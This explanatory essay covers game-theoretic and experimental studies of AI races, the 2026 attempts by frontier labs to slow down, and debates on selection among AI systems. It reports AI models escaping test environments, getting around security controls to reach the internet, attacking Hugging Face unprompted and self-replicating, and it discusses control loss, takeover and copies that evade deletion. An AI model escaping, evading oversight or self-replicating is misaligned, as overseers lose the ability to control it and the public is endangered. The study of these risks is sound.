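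| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. If both race, each gets 2, but each would get 3 if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this matrix leaves out much of the danger. A race would increase the risks of misuse, preventive war and losing control of AI. It could also undermine nuclear deterrence, for example if AI made submarines easier to locate. It would leave less time for safety research at each level of capability, and governments cannot speed up legislation or treaties to match. They therefore reduce the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner would dominate for long, since rivals might be only slightly behind, steal the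 leading model or sabotage data centres. They therefore reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. In their revised matrix, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 and 3) and still better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A country unsure of its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing. Their case depends on the further argument that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, while restraint, deterrence and verified agreements make it less likely. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

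The revised matrix also leaves the payoff of holding back against a racer at 0, although a catastrophe caused by the racer would hurt both sides. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −10 to everyone, the other outcomes keep their original values, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Against a racer, holding back is worth −2 and racing is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6. Each side now does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

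If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe above one in three, a competitor would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The dispute is therefore more about how much danger each additional competitor adds than about how dangerous AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theoretic study of two states, also argues that self-interest could lead them to stop racing.

### Firms that expect a disaster anyway

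A risk of catastrophe that everyone shares can also be a reason to join a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

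They find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that other firms are racing and a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In terms of the worked example, one more firm adds little to the existing danger. This might explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology.

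The same model gives some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make development safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety.

In the models described so far, firms make their decisions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several company leaders had called for a slower pace, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, and once the more capable of the firms' AIs is ahead of it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

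Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they advanced only as fast as safety knowledge. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so if it also adds a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year, both firms would earn more by showing restraint. They may still race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and restraint are, and at high risk only restraint is. These firms care only about profit, and they would restrain themselves more readily if they also cared about harm to others.

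In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information made races more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when the rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for most of a race, since AI companies release new models repeatedly and see one another's products, but Armstrong's might fit a final sprint.

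*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for the gains, disregard for the danger to others, and the wish to beat a rival. Only the last requires a competitor, so a laboratory without rivals could still go too fast for the other two reasons.

### When developers copy whoever succeeds

Selection can produce a race without any of this reasoning. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and sometimes copy one another's strategies. The more successful a strategy is, the more likely others are to copy it. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

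In the main examples, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. In a short race of 100 rounds, the final prize is so large that everything else hardly matters. The table shows approximate average payoffs per round for three probabilities of a setback, scaled so that winning the full prize at the safe speed earns 1. An unsafe winner that avoids a setback earns 1.5 because it wins the same prize in fewer rounds.

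| Developer and rival | 60% risk | 70% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Safe, average over both rivals | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe, average over both rivals | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

When the risk is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5), all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers earn more on average only when the risk is above 78% (1 − 1/(3 × 1.5)). Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though safe development would be better for all of them. Below 33%, unsafe development also spreads, but there it is better for them.

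At 60% risk the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so developers who reasoned about their rivals would also choose to be unsafe. At 70%, a developer facing a safe rival gets 0.50 by staying safe and only 0.45 by switching to unsafe development, so two developers who trusted each other could both remain safe. Copying still spreads unsafe development, because unsafe developers do better on average in a mixed population. From about 67% to 78% risk, selection alone therefore leads to an outcome that foresight could avoid. Foresight wouldn't guarantee safety, though, because if both developers were unsafe, neither would gain by switching alone.

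In a long race of a million rounds, income from products matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies spread much more easily. When the risk is low, they can spread too far for the developers' own good. Suppose the risk is 10% and monitors catch half of all unsafe rounds, with a developer that is caught losing that round's sales. Two unsafe developers then earn 1.35 each per round, while two safe ones earn 1.00 each. But a safe developer competing with an unsafe one earns 1.80 to its rival's 1.08, because customers switch to it whenever the rival is caught, and so others copy the safe developer.

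"Better for all" refers only to the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which competitors share the harm from a setback, and the results for short races were the same. But the models leave out harm to anyone outside the race, so they can't show whether fast development would be good for the public. In short races, adding teams widens the range of conditions under which unsafe development spreads against the developers' common interest.

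The model suits a large industry of small developers better than it suits frontier laboratories. The frontier laboratories are few and have their own strategists, so they can anticipate rivals' moves without waiting to see who succeeds. If they do, changes in their safety policies belong in the Price equation's transmission term rather than its selection term, which covers copying from successful rivals.

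### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant took the role of a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose. A safe move was worth 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. The payoffs per round also favoured unsafe moves:

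| | Rival moves safely | Rival moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe move** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe move** | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The participant with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants shared them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

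In a single round, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback can reverse this. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Complete safety is still hard to sustain, because in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one unsafe move is enough to beat an always-safe rival by half a step and carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback.

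Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected participants to make more safe moves at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe moves 56% of the time at both risk levels.

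The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants behaved differently from the original model. This group chose the unsafe move 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. People therefore responded somewhat to risk, but many gave up a lot of expected money by taking risks when the maximum risk was 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. A participant's odds of moving unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This could mean that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, but it could also partly reflect some pairs being less cautious throughout. In the preregistered regression, which allows for such differences between pairs, the opponent's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

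The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind went with more risk-taking in some situations and less in others. When both participants had just moved safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each participant's first move. When a participant had just moved unsafely and the opponent safely, each step of lead raised the estimated odds by about 19%.

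Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. Participants also didn't copy successful players from other races, so the experiment tests how people respond to a rival, not selection. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated selection separately, with four strategies that could spread by imitation. Under strong selection, the simulation favoured always playing unsafely when the risk was 10%, starting unsafely and then copying the rival when it was 60%, and starting safely and then copying the rival when it was 90%.

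The simulation came closest to the human results when selection was very weak and random changes of strategy were common. At that setting, a player comparing two strategies would have only a 62% chance of adopting the one that earned 50 units more, compared with 50% if earnings had no influence. The model can reproduce people's average behaviour, but mostly because it contains a lot of noise.

### Language models playing the race

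Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%.

The rules and payoffs were identical for all of them, so the experiment replaced the participants and kept the competition, on a small scale. The outcome depended heavily on who was playing, whereas a race that drove every player towards unsafe development would have produced similar behaviour in each case. Individual people also differed from one another more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of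 GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

In some cases, instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the choice of model did. Among the models tested this way, telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played.

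Some of the models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. These failures are a reason not to treat a low share of unsafe moves as evidence that a model deliberately chose safety, though they don't show how well the other seven models understood the race.

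Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that more firms means less safety, but these races don't isolate that effect because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

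## Attempts by AI companies to slow down in 2026

The people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were racing for only £2, but events in the second half of 2026 provided a rough test, among real AI companies, of whether participants' wishes change the field's course. The heads of several frontier laboratories said publicly that they wanted AI to advance more slowly, and two of the laboratories delayed training new models. The same leaders stayed in charge, but they had announced an aim that conflicts with winning a race.

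If competition sets the pace, most leaders who want to slow down will not, and any who do will lose ground to rivals. They may also choose steps that sound large but require little sacrifice. If leaders' own choices set the pace, their stated wishes to slow down should lead to lasting changes, even ones that require large sacrifices. A third possibility, from Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that firms hold back only while they expect their rivals to do the same.

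### From the July letter to the November delay

In June the companies still disagreed about who should decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules. Anthropic did not think one laboratory could achieve much by pausing alone. "It would change who the front-runner is," the company said in a statement quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

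On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter asked only for the means to slow down later, so signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down.

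OpenAI was the first to delay training. In August it paused frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its closed environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. The two reports may concern the same pause. OpenAI later said that it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

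On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

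He also explains that he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators could check whether a company that promises to slow down does so, though they don't slow anything down themselves.

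Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea more cautiously. President Trump rejected it within two days. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended it.

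OpenAI, however, was still discussing pacing in October, when Altman presented three proposals for it to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. By November, the White House had also acted, at least on evaluators, by issuing an accord that advocated similar steps across the industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

That second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the other steps:

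- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into better capabilities.
- It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

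The training delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety by January. Unlike OpenAI's pause, the delay was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as safety techniques improve.

### How six weeks can become three days

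*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

But the delay may do little to postpone danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the project's computer model of AI progress, which accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research and projects how much later a milestone would arrive under a given restriction. The project's forecasters think the figure is slightly too low.

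The estimate is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Suppose the postponed model would have made research 6% faster. Over a six-week delay, researchers would fall behind by 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, they would fall behind by 42 days' work, which would take 21 days to make up at the higher speed. The size of the setback therefore depends on how much the next model would help. The numbers in these examples are not the project's own.

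They also assume that the dangerous capabilities will appear only in a later model. If the postponed model is itself dangerous, postponing it could delay the danger by up to six weeks, provided no other company develops the same capabilities first.

Rojas reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because one company's next model can come out weeks late while the capabilities that worry forecasters arrive only days late, since those capabilities depend on many models and several companies.

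Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay AI progress more than the training delay, though it sounds less demanding, because it would apply to every new frontier model while the training delay happens only once. If the wait stayed in force while AI took over its own development, Lifland expects that AI able to do the work of the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks late, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work about four weeks late. So far, Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

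These figures measure only time, not what the reassigned employees achieve, even though Anthropic said it delayed to improve security and alignment. Yicai reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Still, Anthropic's six-week delay in November was far shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause as soon as possible, thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

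It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the pause. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and now need its chips for the later stages of their training. In that case, pausing pretraining would hardly slow the company down. The pause in releases is hard to judge for the same reason. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, so a gap of some weeks before the next release would have been normal anyway. Outsiders cannot compare the company's earlier training plans with what it does now, though evaluators inside the company could.

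### A deliberately lower score

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot did not slow down, but it weakened the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Before releasing the model in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

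A field that selects on scores should discourage such a choice, but Moonshot made it anyway. It gave up little, since the previous model had scored 33% and the new one kept 48 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about five-sixths. Few ordinary customers need a model that can break into computers. Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the models with downloadable weights on one general index in early December.

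The case is evidence that a developer can refuse to maximise one particular score when its overall position doesn't depend on it. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same for general capability, on which customers and investors compare laboratories. Removing the material also didn't reverse the direction of change, since the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

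### Whether one laboratory should pause alone

In the autumn of 2026, people worried about AI disagreed about whether a laboratory that thinks the race is dangerous should stop even if the others don't. Anthropic's earlier remark about the front-runner raises the same question.

The writer Scott Alexander argued against this in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA's supporters believe that companies concerned about safety must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that concerned employees should resign, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

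Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it probably won't happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. First, the companies most concerned about safety build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become seriously dangerous, they agree to pause among themselves and work on making one system safe. They then release it just before the other companies catch up.

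This plan needs careful people at the leading companies, and SURA would remove them. Suppose ten laboratories are racing and two are willing to stop. Once those two stop, the share of racing laboratories willing to stop falls from 20% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for the whole change.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. Irving defends limited or conditional pauses. A laboratory would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, or all its capabilities research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Its researchers would keep their jobs and move to safety work and products.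 If the other laboratories didn't follow, it would resume training.

Pausing is easier to justify if a laboratory can resume when others don't follow. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a laboratory that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops powerful AI itself and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose the chance is 95% if everyone pauses. Stopping for good then improves the odds only if the others are more than 57% likely to follow. If the laboratory instead stops briefly and resumes if nobody follows, lowering the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, a 7% chance that the others will follow is enough to justify the attempt.

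Irving points out that a conditional pause requires the laboratory to decide whether its rivals have really paused, and whether they did so because of its example. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. He therefore rejects Alexander's view that a conditional pause must be easier to obtain than an unconditional one.

Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's proposal in that it is limited, the company defined it alone, and researchers moved to other work. But Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own safety and security, whatever its rivals do, so a rival could not prolong the delay by pausing too.

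Buterin objects to Plan C itself, arguing that in practice it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing. In both, the good side accelerates so that it can act before the bad side becomes dangerous, and most sides in a conflict believe they are the good one. Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety, though he accepted that those companies might fail to agree (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

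That failure is the plan's weak point. Mowshowitz grants that much of the hope may lie in cases where no global pause happens, and calls this Alexander's strongest argument. But he expects reasonable calls to stop to help under either plan. Plan C also requires companies to spend years learning to race and then pause when they are closest to the prize. The delays of 2026 are mild evidence that companies can pause, but they had much less to lose by stopping in 2026 than they would at that point.

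### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics doubt that the companies' leaders are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He concludes from this that the industry cannot restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering, which later raised $81 billion. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because government penalties back up the supervisors.

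David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A leading company could well benefit from a rule that slows everyone equally, because it would keep its lead. Large companies can also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones.

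This explains support for common rules better than it explains a delay by one company, because a leader that stops alone risks losing its lead. OpenAI also made a sacrifice alone when it ruled out an IPO in 2026 because of safety concerns. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) suggests that this may have given Anthropic more room for its own IPO.

A company that stops alone can still benefit if investors, customers or recruits admire the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. If investors punished every delay, the shares would have been expected to fall. But rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the delay may not have caused the rise.

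Amodei's strategy depends on the idea that good conduct can be profitable. In what he calls a race to the top, a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff because of it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that almost every time, those companies then became much more interested in it. This is also a selection process, one that rewards caution. But it can spread only the kinds of caution that recruits and customers notice and like, and a long halt in research might drive those people away.

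Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into both the race for safer practices and the race for superintelligence.

In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. But he also asks for legislation to slow the whole industry, so he evidently doesn't expect the good intentions of separate companies to be enough. This puts his position closer to that of his critics than the argument over his motives suggests. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about how much slowing is necessary and whether America can do it without an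 agreement with China.

### Four months of evidence

In just over four months, between the July letter and early December, two leading companies held back training, and one of them says it lost ground by doing so. The claim that competition rules out any restraint that would put a company at a disadvantage is therefore too strong, unless both delays did the companies far less harm than they suggest.

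A weaker version of the claim fits the record well. No leading company has stopped research into capabilities, and OpenAI's pause began only after one of its models had escaped control. A company that cared only about profit might pause after such a failure, to avoid lawsuits or a worse accident. Anthropic's delay, which had no such trigger, is better evidence of choice, but critics were pressuring the company. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it.

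A short delay is only weak evidence about whether a company is free to choose its pace or is driven by competition, because it could happen in either case. Suppose a company free to choose would announce a six-week delay twice as often as one driven by competition. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should then, after seeing such a delay, be 67% confident that the company was free to choose. If a company held back for a year while its rivals released better models, that would be much stronger evidence of choice, since competition should make that very rare.

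Anthropic's decision in January will be a small further test. The company has said it will extend the delay if its safety work falls short. If it does so after a rival has overtaken it, the case that companies can choose to slow down will be stronger. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn little unless the evaluators can say whether it met its own standard.

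## Selection among AI systems

Laboratories decide which AI systems to keep and copy, and those decisions influence how AI behaves. A developer may train several versions of a model and continue with the best one. A company may try different system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, and reuse whichever earns the most money. Features of one system can therefore pass to the next through its parameters, its prompt, or text it generated that developers use for training.

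### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this copying is likely to produce AI systems that act against human interests. He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces may weaken safety measures, leaving natural selection as a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Some developers might build altruistic systems, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

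He illustrates this with a story in which companies give their AI agents different constraints. Careful companies tell an agent not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell it not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it generally does better.

Suppose a law-abiding agent earns its company $100 a month, a less scrupulous one earns $105, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If half of all agents are law-abiding at the start, 36% are after a year and 5% after five years. If the less scrupulous agent also has a one-in-five chance each month of a $50 fine, it earns $95 a month on average, and after five years 96% of agents are law-abiding.

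Selection therefore favours law-breaking only if enforcement is weak. Hendrycks expects control to weaken because companies will stop checking an AI's work after months or years without a mistake. Later, AI systems may develop their own successors, and many generations could pass within minutes.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Developers, customers and regulators influence which systems multiply, and they mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich do agree that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger society if they "go feral", that is, reproduce without human supervision.

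*Evolvable AI*, a warning that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *PNAS* in April 2026, distinguishes breeder settings, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where success depends on surviving in an open environment. One of its examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such experiments produce parasites and deception although nobody selects for either.

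Müller and colleagues think that even selective breeding of AI systems could lead to a loss of control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to manage, but AI developers select for intelligence. Müller and colleagues expect this to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

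They also warn that imperfect attempts at control favour whatever can evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose someone tries to delete 100,000 copies of an AI system. A hundred of the copies can evade the deletion tool, which removes 99% of the others each time it runs. After one run, 100 evaders and 999 others remain, so evaders make up 9% of the survivors. After a second run, they make up 91%. If the survivors can copy themselves, most of the new copies will be able to evade the tool too.

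Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that runs commands on a computer gains new ways to cause harm as it becomes more skilled. So the chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't create a wish for power, but weaker evidence that people can easily control any skilled system.

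The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues think the copying of these models is more like ecology than husbandry, because many different users influence which versions spread, and some of them want systems that are addictive or hard to filter. Boudry calls this breeding by many people, as when countless medieval farmers produced different crop varieties. He thinks their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous traits. Someone who breeds an AI system for fraud does harm, but the system still does what its breeder wants.

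*PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's objections in July, along with a response. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million uses will produce about ten failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, so it can endanger far more people than a dog with a hidden fault.

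The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say they could allow an ecosystem to develop. They want regulators to prepare for the worst case because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people would give up, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. He also expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without eliminating them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

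It can be hard to tell when a system has moved from one setting to the other. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of their test environment, but an ecosystem would also require agents to copy themselves, pass on their differences and survive at different rates. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore calls for measurable criteria for an AI deployment's capacity to evolve, so that regulators know when to step in.

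### A market that selected for wrong answers

Even when people control reproduction, they may not get the traits they want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

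Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market worked, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rules either. No agent could plan to exploit the market, so any adaptation had to come from selection or from a bias in the rewriting.

To measure that bias, they added a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

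| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The payment rules put the agents under heavy pressure. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in five rounds. In the token market, an agent had to write no more than 100 tokens per answer. The average agent lost about 209 units in the first round and about 60 in the last, so the pressure to write less eased a lot but did not disappear.

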